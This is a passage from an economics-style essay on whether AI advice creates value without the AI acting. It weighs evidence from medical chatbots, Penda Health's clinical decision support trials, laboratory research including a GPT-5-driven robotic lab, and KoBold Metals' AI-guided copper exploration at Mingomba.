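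These losses multiply, as in O-ring production. The AI mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one at most half as often. If they had recognised every relevant suggestion, their success rate would have risen to 69%. If they had stayed equally bad at recognising relevant suggestions, but the AI had made them as often as it did when it read the whole scenario, the rate would have risen only to about 48%.

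The advice on the level of care was itself often wrong. Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the right level only 56% of the time, while participants chose correctly about 43% of the time with or without AI. Perfect communication would therefore have improved participants' choices only moderately.

The study's participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But higher scores on medical exams wouldn't show that this problem had gone away. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam-style tests nor conversations in which another AI played the patient predicted how well people did with the same models.

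### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had trouble at first getting its clinicians to use its AI adviser, AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

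Penda then redesigned AI Consult to review the patient's record automatically as the clinician filled it in. The new version, based on GPT-4o, showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before they could continue, but they didn't have to follow it, and AI Consult couldn't change a prescription itself.

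*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the new version. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7–24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7–18%). By the panel's strict standards, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, since AI Consult encouraged longer notes and the panel never saw the patients.

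During the first month, the reductions had been only 6% and 4%, and neither was clearly different from zero. Clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it, even though Penda judged most of the alerts to be good. It responded in several ways:

- **Coaching.** Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the alerts, and clinicians who often ignored them got individual help.
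- **Comparison with colleagues.** Penda told clinicians how they ranked against their peers at resolving red alerts.
- **Timing.** Some clinicians had been filling in the record after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, when it was awkward to change the plan. Penda taught them to do it during the visit.
- **Speed.** Engineers cut the average response time to less than three seconds.

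The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult, but stayed at about 40% in the control group. The software logged alerts for the control group without showing them. This is good evidence that take-up of advice can improve a lot while people keep full control. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from coaching, because Penda made the software faster and refined its alerts at around the same time.

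Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35%, so they were making fewer serious mistakes before they saw any advice. But the median visit with AI Consult took 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 in the control group. If clinicians' time were the only limit, a clinic with AI Consult would see about a fifth fewer patients.

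OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees were co-authors. The panel wasn't told which clinicians had used AI, which reduces the risk of bias, but OpenAI still had an interest in a favorable result.

### Whether patients got better

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda technical help and computing credits but had no role in the analysis.

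The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. It happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

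The trial therefore doesn't show that AI Consult made patients healthier, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a 50% fall in treatment failures. If failures had fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would have dropped from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a change much too small for a trial of this size to detect.

Independent doctors again judged the care to be better. The odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of developing and maintaining the system, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

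Take-up was poor in this trial, which gave clinicians no additional incentives to use the alerts. The doctors who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response to the advice was not justified in 72% of cases.

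### Low take-up is not a shortage of hands

Take-up limits the value of medical advice, as it does in call centres, where staff ignored most of the suggestions they could have sent with a click. A second nurse wouldn't help a clinician who dismisses a correct warning, or a patient who doesn't tell the AI about an important symptom, though an extra worker should help if execution is the bottleneck. Acting on good advice can even mean less work. In one example from Penda, AI Consult's warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription.

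Medicine also has execution limits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which AI Consult's double-checking helped Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medicine. The infant may also need surgery. The advice was valuable partly because a specialist was available. More diagnoses like this would achieve much less in a district with no heart surgeon.

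The Penda trial may contain other examples. Clinicians with AI Consult classified 1,447 adults as at risk of diabetes but tested only 74 of them, and the rate was similarly low in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why. An AI that ordered the test automatically could help if clinicians forgot to order it, but would change little if patients couldn't afford the test or didn't want it.

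The clearest case for some automation is saving clinicians' time. Korom and colleagues suggest that future systems could update the medical record once a clinician has confirmed the change. Such an AI agent would reduce clerical work and leave the medical decision to a person. It could save some of the extra 3.4 minutes per visit. But the later trial found a median visit of 11 minutes in both groups, so AI Consult doesn't always slow clinicians down that much.

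### Could better explanation be enough?

Many of these failures can be remedied without letting the AI act. A chatbot can ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, as a doctor would. It can suggest fewer conditions, say which one is most urgent and check that the patient has understood. Letting the AI book an appointment or call an ambulance wouldn't supply the missing symptoms. Even with complete information, the models in Bean's study would have chosen the wrong level of care 44% of the time.

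A more convincing adviser may also be more convincing when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which doctors tended to follow an AI's diagnostic advice even when it was mistaken. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulation with 223 health workers, wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. It adds that explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in bad advice.

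Better explanations therefore have to help people tell good advice from bad. In an invented example, an AI is right in 90 out of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 75. The doctor is still right three-quarters of the time when rejecting correct advice, and corrects every AI mistake he or she catches.

| Correct advice the doctor follows | AI mistakes the doctor catches | Correct decisions out of 100 |
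|---|---|---|
| 60% | Half | 86 |
| 90% | Half | 93 |
| 90% | None | 88 |
| AI decides alone | None | 90 |

A doctor who often ignores good advice gets worse results than the AI would alone. If the doctor follows more of the good advice and still catches the AI's mistakes, the results are better than the AI's alone. Counting correct decisions also treats all errors as equally serious. Catching one AI mistake that would send a patient home with a life-threatening condition may be worth several unnecessary tests.

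AI systems still make mistakes of that kind. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health service, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The service recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice changed when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors.

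These tests support keeping a human check if the person can recognise the AI's errors. Untrained patients are poor judges of a chatbot's diagnosis, as Bean's participants showed. A clinician who can examine the patient is more likely to catch an error, because the AI may not have all the facts. Some Penda clinicians complained that AI Consult objected to injections even when the record showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

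But when clinicians at Penda checked the AI's advice, they appear to have rejected far more good advice than bad. Reviewers in the later trial rated only about 4% of the advice in red alerts as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, but judged that clinicians had responded wrongly to 72% of the alerts. These figures still don't justify letting the AI prescribe, because the reviewers didn't compare the harm from one unsafe prescription with the harm from many small omissions.

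During the first month of Korom's study, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts. A clinic could let the software send unanswered alerts to a second clinician. This would go slightly beyond pure advice, but a person would still decide how to treat the patient.

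## Laboratory research

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help human scientists first, and many of those scientists work in laboratories. A doctor can often judge an AI's advice on the spot, but researchers may not know whether a hypothesis is right until someone tests it. Because people in a laboratory have to carry out the advice even to learn whether it was good, human execution should be more likely to limit the value of advice there than elsewhere.

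### Beginners at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much AI advice helps people with almost no laboratory experience, to find out whether AI could help amateurs acquire skills that somebody might misuse. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They were given five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow, with a goal for each task but no instructions.

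Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four participants with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit from AI.

The other results were a little better for AI. In the core task that involved growing cells, 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Chance alone would produce a gap in success rates that large about 6% of the time. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes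 success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, however, so anything from a modest harm to a large benefit is plausible.

The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show that the advice was useless.

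One possible reason for the low success rates is a lack of *tacit skill*, which people learn through practice and demonstration and can't easily put into words. An experienced biologist can recognize unhealthy cells and handle cells without contaminating them, but a beginner may not be able to learn this from a written explanation. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show these skills.

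But tacit skill doesn't explain all the results. Growing cells depends heavily on it, yet beginners did unexpectedly well at that task, and AI seemed to help most there. They had more trouble with a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and chemicals, because the models often gave wrong answers. Better manual skill wouldn't have helped much with that. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were right about equally often.

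Some participants may also not have made full use of the models. Two-fifths of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. However, those who used AI more did no better in the cell task, so encouraging people to use it more might not have made much difference.

The trial doesn't show how much experts would gain. They already have the manual skills, know what to ask and can recognise many wrong answers, so they could use good advice immediately. But they may already know much of what the AI would tell them, like the best customer support workers. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended, and a model that chose DNA fragments correctly would remove one of the main obstacles.

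Laboratories also rarely rely on beginners, because a company that needs someone to grow cells can usually hire a technician. The trial therefore shows what AI advice is worth when no skilled person is available to carry it out, which is when it should be worth least.

### AI hypotheses and human experiments

Google's Co-Scientist, announced in 2025, is designed for experts. Several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise one another's ideas and rank the results, and human scientists decide what to test. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, asked it how some virus-like particles that carry genes between bacteria spread without the tail that such particles normally need to get into a cell. Biologists had already found, but not yet published, that the particles pick up tails from other viruses.

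Co-Scientist took about two days to rank the same explanation first, whereas the biologists' research had taken several years. Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London, one of the biologists, called its main hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results", as Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports.

Co-Scientist's two days of work could have replaced only part of the biologists' several years of research, because the biologists also proved the explanation, while Co-Scientist only suggested it. Gottweis and colleagues chose a solved problem because validating an AI's hypothesis can take decades. If the biologists had started with the right hypothesis, they would have avoided some wrong turns but would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed it. If the research took five years and three went on wrong turns, starting with the right hypothesis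 would have made it 2.5 times as fast. If only one year went on wrong turns, it would have been 1.25 times as fast.

Putting together an answer is also easier when all the parts are available. José Penadés, who led the research with Costa, said that everything Co-Scientist needed was already published, but in different places. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it was not constrained by the biologists' mistaken assumption that the particles could only get tails from viruses in the same cell.

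Co-Scientist gave four other hypotheses, all of which Penadés thought made sense. His team had never considered one of them and began to investigate it. In two days, the AI had confirmed one thing the biologists already knew and given them up to four new projects. When hypotheses can be produced this quickly, laboratories are likely to have more ideas worth testing than time to test them.

By 2026, scientists had tested some AI suggestions without knowing beforehand whether they were right. Stanford researchers used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis (scarring), and it suggested vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the drug reduced one disease-related change in laboratory-grown liver tissue by 91%. Doctors already know a lot about the drug's safety, which should save some time,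 but only a trial in patients can show whether it treats the disease.

In another project, AI agents designed 92 nanobodies, which are tiny proteins that work like antibodies. A laboratory tested them and found that two attached to the spike protein of recent variants of the Covid-19 virus, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job*. Two useful candidates may be well worth the cost of testing 92, but identifying them required the laboratory tests.

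Robin, a system described in Clinical Laboratory International, also helps after the experiment. Its agents search the literature, interpret laboratory results and propose follow-up experiments. This advice covers most of the thinking in a research project, so physical work makes up a larger share of what is left for people.

### A laboratory run by robots

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues replaced most of that physical work with robots. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to lower the cost of making protein without living cells, which involves mixing DNA, an extract from bacteria and various chemicals. GPT-5 designed batches of recipes, software checked that the robots could make them, and the robots mixed the ingredients and measured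 how much protein each recipe produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

The project went through six such rounds in six months. It tested about 36,000 recipes, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds. The best recipe made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another team had recently reported. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

People still did quite a lot:

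- **Programming.** Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that told the robots how to carry out an experiment.
- **Supplies.** They prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought additional chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested.
- **Improving the process.** They changed some of the ingredient solutions to make the robots' measurements more reliable, and halfway through they introduced a better bacterial extract and a different DNA template.
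- **Final tests.** They retested the most promising recipes by hand in small tubes. The headline figure of $422 comes from these tubes, because the recipes produced much less protein on the robots' plates.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave it internet access, data analysis tools and the other team's paper, but that round was also the first to use the improved extract and DNA. The researchers had no comparison group in which human experts or a conventional search program designed the same number of experiments.

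A large part of the saving also seems to come from using less extract and DNA, which GPT-5 didn't decide to do. These two ingredients accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the robots normally added a fixed, smaller amount of each. If the robots had used as much as the other team and got the same yield, the best recipe would have cost about $530 a gram, a saving of 24% instead of 40%. Some of that 24% may also have come from the better ingredients that people supplied.

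OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and one production system, and that the work needed human oversight. When the researchers tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, they detected nine of them. OpenAI sells the model and Ginkgo sells the laboratory equipment, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

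The experiment is still useful evidence about bottlenecks. Scientific American reports that GPT-5 took about an hour per round to analyse the results and propose new experiments. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so a faster model would hardly have shortened the project. The robots couldn't remove every delay either, because each mixture usually had to sit for 20 hours while the protein formed.

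However, the project probably didn't need an AI agent. GPT-5 produced its designs as files, and a scientist could have passed them to Ginkgo's software. If that had taken a day per round, it would have added six days to a six-month project. Most of the benefit of automation came from the robots, and a laboratory can pay for robots whether or not the AI has permission to operate them. This supports claim (b), that firms can buy execution, although here machines would do the work. Permission to act would matter more if experiments were as quick as software tests.

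Experiments would still cost money if no human had to carry them out. Smith and colleagues say that in an automated laboratory, materials cost more than staff. Choosing experiments better would therefore still be valuable.

### How the gain depends on AI's share of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much unlimited AI could speed up research when it can do only some of the tasks. Like Charles Jones in his work on unlimited software, he uses the weak-link formula. He assumes that a research organisation has a fixed budget, so when AI makes some tasks almost free, the organisation can spend more on the others.

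Let s be the share of research spending that already goes on machines and other non-labor costs, and h the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do after AI has taken over the rest. If everything except those human tasks becomes infinitely productive, research speeds up by at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{h(1-s)}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones sets s at one-third, roughly what US and other official statistics suggest. His main examples use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, which makes the exponent 2. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, h is 0.75 and research becomes at most four times as fast. If AI replaces humans in 90% of those tasks, the limit is 225 times as fast.

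These limits are too high for most laboratories, because they assume that microscopes, buildings and materials also become infinitely productive. Jones warns that the limits would be further out of reach if they didn't. Suppose instead that AI makes only the tasks it takes over from people infinitely productive, and everything else on which the laboratory spends money stays the same. The amount left in the denominator is then h(1−s) + s, which gives much lower limits:

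| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Limit if all machines also become infinitely productive | Limit if equipment and materials stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 6.25 |
| 100% | No limit | 9 |

The last column shows how the possible speedup depends on the share of the work AI can do. If planning and analysis make up half of the human tasks in a laboratory, even an AI that gave perfect advice could make research only 2.25 times as fast. If robots also took over most of the physical tasks, so that people did only 10% of what they do today, the limit would rise to 6.25 times. In pure mathematics, where equipment costs little and nearly all the work is thinking, an AI that did 90% of the work could speed research up by nearly 100 times without doing any physical tasks.

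The estimates depend a lot on σ. Jones bases his value partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field had a σ of about 0.5. But that study looked at changes in a team's people, not its machines. If σ were two-thirds, the limit for 90% in the last column would be about 16 instead of 6.25.

Even the smaller gains in the table would be worth a lot. A 1.44-fold increase, the limit when AI takes over a quarter of the tasks, would raise productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6% if it happened throughout the economy and lasted. After 150 years, people would be about 47 times as rich as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. But Jones expects the long-run gain to be smaller than the initial one because further progress tends to get harder.

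### Doing fewer experiments

The calculation so far treats planning and testing as separate tasks, but better planning can reduce the number of tests, as in the earlier example of engineers who built two prototypes instead of five. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) include this effect in their model in *AI in Science*. They divide research into four stages (choosing a question, generating ideas, designing what to test and testing it) and multiply the productivity of the stages together. If AI doubles the productivity of the design stage, scientific output in the model doubles, even if each test takes as long as before.

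Suppose a laboratory needs a week to test each candidate drug in cells, and one in 20 works. Finding one that works takes an average of 20 weeks. If AI advice improves the odds to one in five, the average falls to five weeks, so the laboratory finds working candidates four times as fast with the same staff and equipment. This is a strong argument against the claim that slow experiments limit the value of advice.

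But the laboratory still has to run at least one test, and it usually has to confirm the result. If confirmation takes another 15 weeks, the total falls from 35 weeks to 20, which is only 1.75 times as fast. Even if the AI always picked the right candidate first, the total would be 16 weeks, or 2.2 times as fast. The advice would save much more time if failures normally showed up only after the 15 weeks of further tests, because each of the 19 failures avoided would then have taken those 15 weeks as well.

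Economists disagree about how much this has helped so far. Agrawal and colleagues regard AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a strong aid to design. Benjamin Jones regards it as an enormous improvement in one task that has not, by itself, done much to speed up drug development. Both could be right, since knowing a protein's shape helps chemists choose which molecules to test but doesn't show whether a molecule is safe or effective in patients. Agrawal and colleagues also accept that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall progress for a long time.

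Better choices should save the most experiments in fields with plenty of past results for AI to learn from. Where there is little data, Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain important. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 gave some evidence of useful prior knowledge when it suggested several ingredients that had been critical to the other team's success before seeing that team's paper. But the project still needed tens of thousands of tests, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many GPT-5 saved.

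Better advice may also lead laboratories to run more experiments. Pak, whose laboratory tested the AI-designed nanobodies, told Biohub that the project let his team test many more well-conceived ideas. Suppose each test costs €1,000 and a success is worth €15,000. If one candidate in 20 works, finding a success costs €20,000 on average, so the laboratory shouldn't run the tests. If better advice raises the success rate to one in five, the cost falls to €5,000, and the laboratory should run as many tests as it can.

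## Mineral exploration

Like a laboratory, a mining company has to decide which tests are worth running. Its tests are boreholes, which can cost millions of dollars, and most of them find nothing worth mining. An AI can estimate where the ore lies, and people then hire a rig and drill. If the advice is good, the company can gain a lot without drilling any faster, so mineral exploration is probably the most favourable kind of work for claim (b).

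### How much a better estimate is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a signal instead of before. If a is the action, x the unknown state of the world, s the signal and U the payoff, then

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,x)\mid s]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,x)]$$

The first term is the average of the expected payoffs from the best action for each possible signal, weighted by how likely each signal is. The second term is the payoff from the best action without a signal. The value is zero if every signal leads to the same action. It can't be negative for someone who interprets the signal correctly, because they can always ignore it.

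Suppose a company has 100 sites, each with a 1% chance of a deposit worth $200 million, and drilling a site costs $5 million. Drilling a random site brings in $2 million on average, a loss of $3 million, so the company doesn't drill. An AI model then flags ten sites where the chance is 5%. Drilling one of these brings in $10 million on average, a gain of $5 million, so the company drills all ten. It leaves the other 90 alone because each now has only a 0.56% chance. The model is therefore worth $50 million on average, even though it doesn't speed up drilling.

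Without the model, drilling would have to become 70% cheaper to produce the same gain, and the company would have to drill all 100 sites. But the $50 million gain is an average, and there is a 60% chance that all ten sites are empty and the company loses $50 million.

The model's value changes a lot with the assumptions (all figures except the descriptions are in millions of dollars):

| Assumptions | Profit without the model | Profit with the model | Value of the model |
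|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged sites have only a 2% chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drilling costs half as much | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| A deposit is worth $1 billion | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| A deposit is worth $1 billion, but the company can drill only ten sites | 50 | 450 | 400 |

Advice is valuable only if it changes what the company does, however high the stakes. A model that doubles the odds of finding a deposit at ten sites is worthless if drilling them still loses money, or if deposits are so valuable that the company would drill every site anyway. In the last row, contrary to the usual bottleneck argument, having few rigs makes advice about where to put them more valuable, because each wasted hole takes the place of a better one.

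### What KoBold's models do

KoBold Metals, a Californian company founded in 2018, uses AI to look for copper, lithium, nickel and cobalt. Its president, Josh Goldman, believes information is the scarce input in mining. He said in Canadian Mining Journal's *Gates, Bezos-backed KoBold says Zambia copper find largest in a decade* that the world is short of high-quality projects, not capital, and that "for a great project, there will be capital."

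Goldman has an obvious interest in this view, but there is some evidence for it. The average cost of discovering a base-metal deposit rose from $23 million in the 1980s to $64 million in the 2000s, according to figures from the consultancy MinEx cited by BCG. One reason is that companies have already found most of the large deposits visible at the surface. IIMP's *Track 1*, a paper for the 2026 World Mining Congress, attributes the fall in discoveries mainly to poor methods rather than a shortage of ore.

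KoBold collects old maps, surveys and drilling records, some more than a century old, and trains models to detect faint signs of buried ore. Whitehead (2026), in *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium*, describes its geologists in the Congolese bush with precise GPS units and tablets linked to an AI system. According to Mining for Zambia (2023), if the data show an unusual rock formation, the models give a range of possible depths with a probability for each, whereas explorers commonly settle on one best estimate. Geologists and data scientists then decide together where to survey, sample and drill.

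Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent prospector v2.0*, describe a program for planning boreholes that KoBold staff developed with researchers at Stanford University. They call it an "intelligent agent", but it recommends drilling locations and people drill them, so it is advice-only AI in the sense used here. It works as follows:

1. Geologists propose several hypotheses about how the ore formed. One might say that the area contains a single *graben*, a block of land that has sunk between faults, where the copper-bearing layer is thicker. Another might say that it contains two.
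2. The program assigns a probability to each hypothesis and to the many possible maps of thickness and copper content that fit it.
3. It recommends the next borehole, taking into account what the result could reveal about where to drill afterward.
4. People drill the hole, and the program updates its probabilities. If two hypotheses were equally likely and the result is four times as likely under one of them, that one rises to 80%.
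5. The program recommends another hole, or advises the company to develop the deposit or give up.

The program also compares the geologists' hypotheses with one that nobody believes, in which the ore is scattered at random. If random scatter explains the borehole data better, the geologists' hypotheses are probably all wrong, and they have to think of new ones. In one simulation without this check, the program didn't have the correct hypothesis and abandoned a very profitable deposit. People therefore still had to judge what might be underground, at least in 2024.

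Mern and colleagues tested the program on 17 simulated deposits. Its decisions about whether to develop them were as accurate as those of a company that drilled a regular grid of 36 holes, and it needed fewer than half as many holes. The deposits came from the same family of models that the program used, so the test shows that the calculation works when the ground resembles the model. The grid is also a weak benchmark, because an experienced geologist who chose each hole after seeing the last one might have done better than the grid too.

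Canadian Mining Journal's *AI could cut mineral exploration drilling by fivefold, says Stanford's Jef Caers* reports a larger claim by one of the program's developers. Even if the claim is right, drilling fewer holes is not always the best goal. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data* (2026) distinguishes methods that predict where ore lies from those that identify which new measurement would reduce uncertainty most. A measurement can greatly reduce uncertainty about a deposit's size and still be worth nothing if the company would build the mine whatever the result.

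### What was already known at Mingomba

KoBold's best-known project is Mingomba, a copper deposit in northern Zambia. Fortune (2024) reported that the company announced an "extraordinary" discovery there in February 2024, and that Goldman compared it in size and grade with Kakula, a very large and rich mine across the border. Semafor's *AI-driven copper mine in Zambia breaks ground* (2026) says that KoBold used AI to help find a "previously unknown" deposit on the site.

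But earlier owners had known for years that the site contained a lot of rich copper ore. Around 2010, African Rainbow Minerals and its partner Vale announced a three-year exploration programme for "area A". Engineering News' *Feasibility study to be completed by year-end* reports that they later renamed it the Lubambe extension area. KoBold's project took over that site under the name Mingomba.

| Date | Ore reported (million tonnes) | Average copper content |
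|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 105 | 3.66% |
| October 2020 | 135 | 3.65% |
| December 2022, when KoBold announced its investment | 247 | 3.64% |

The 2013 and 2020 figures come from Mining Weekly (2013, 2020). The 2020 report also gives a total of 8.5 million tonnes of copper, far more than 135 million tonnes of ore with that copper content would hold. If that total is right, the earlier owners had already found nearly all of the 9 million tonnes of copper that KoBold reported when it bought in.

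KoBold described Mingomba at the time as the richest large undeveloped copper resource in the world and said that parts of it contained 5% copper or more, in a press release that appears in TechTrends' *Kobold Investing $150 Million To Explore Zambian Copper Using AI*. Drilling had not yet reached the edge of the ore in several directions. According to Mining Technology, KoBold agreed to pay the owners of the neighbouring mine $115 million for a majority stake and to spend another $35 million on exploration.

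KoBold may have discovered a larger or richer part of Mingomba, which was already a known copper deposit, and that could be very valuable. The earlier owners planned to produce up to 160,000 tonnes of copper a year, while KoBold plans 300,000. At $10,000 a tonne, the extra copper would sell for $1.4 billion a year, so the AI would have paid for itself even if it accounted for only a small part of the increase. The rest of the increase could come from more drilling, more money or a more ambitious plan.

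The public evidence isn't enough to separate these causes. Mern and colleagues say that their method helped map the deposit, but that they can't disclose how KoBold used it at Mingomba while the company is still planning the mine. IIMP's paper calls Mingomba the most important real example of AI that plans drilling and says the method was much more efficient there than drilling on a grid, but its source for this is an earlier paper on the method. InvestMETS's *New investors take KoBold backing to $1b* calls the public details about the deposit extremely thin and notes that reports keep repeating the figure of 247 million tonnes. The $1 billion in its title is the amount investors have put into KoBold, which reflects their expectations rather than how much copper the AI has found.

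### Why hit rates are hard to measure

The obvious test of an exploration model is its *hit rate*, the share of recommended sites that contain a deposit worth mining. KoBold claims that its field results show "material improvements over conventional exploration methods", but its 2022 release gives no hit rate. Mern and colleagues, some of whom work for KoBold, acknowledge that it is "poorly documented" how often AI-generated maps of promising areas have led to discoveries.

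A few successes would be weak evidence that the model works, because a company with a useless model could also get lucky. In the invented example, a company that drilled ten random sites would have about a 10% chance of at least one discovery, compared with 40% for a company that drilled the ten flagged sites. To reliably tell a 5% hit rate from a 1% hit rate, researchers would need to drill about 280 sites of each kind, at a total cost of $2.8 billion.

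A cheaper test would use every borehole, including those that find no ore worth mining. Before drilling, the company would record the model's and a geologist's predictions of copper content and thickness at each location. It would then publish all the predictions and results. This would show whether the model or the geologist was more accurate, although a model could predict ordinary rock well and still miss the rare deposit that makes exploration profitable.

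### The years after a discovery

Better advice has not removed much of the physical work at Mingomba. KoBold has drilled more than 100,000 metres there, according to Zambia Monitor. That equals roughly 60 holes down to the ore, which lies about 1,700 metres underground.

KoBold broke ground on the $2.3 billion mine in spring 2026, before finishing the engineering studies. Miningmx's *KoBold breaks ground on giant Zambia copper mine* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, says that the mine will need large pumps because the region's rock is very wet, and that KoBold has not yet brought a mine into production. Workers should start sinking the shafts in early 2027 and produce the first copper in the early 2030s, according to Miningmx's *KoBold starts development of Zambia copper project*.

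Mfikeyi Makayi, who runs KoBold's African business, says projects like this typically take more than 15 years to reach production. Terra AI (2026), which sells similar software and is run by Mern, puts the average from discovery to production at 17 years. Both companies benefit if people think the usual process is slow, so these figures are only a rough guide. *KoBold Metals uses AI to hunt Africa's critical minerals* (Ajao) reports KoBold's claim that it went from discovery to development in about five years. That claim leaves out the earlier owners' work, and the time from the 2013 estimate to the first copper will probably be nearly 20 years.

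This delay reduces the value of good advice. In the invented example, suppose the $200 million is a deposit's value on the day of discovery if the mine opens 15 years later. If investors discount future money at 10% a year, opening the same mine five years sooner would raise that value to $322 million. The ten flagged sites would then be worth $111 million instead of $50 million. So even in this example, faster execution could add more value than the model did. But faster execution would add nothing without the model, because drilling random sites would still lose money.

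An AI agent could probably remove only a small part of the delay. It might help prepare permit applications or order equipment, but people and machines would still have to sink the shafts and pump out the water.

### Skill and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, give a theoretical reason why the value of advice might depend more on people's judgment than on how well they carry out the work. The title comes from Steve Jobs, who compared computers to bicycles because they let people do more with less effort. In their model, someone improves a piece of work in several rounds, and three abilities affect the result:

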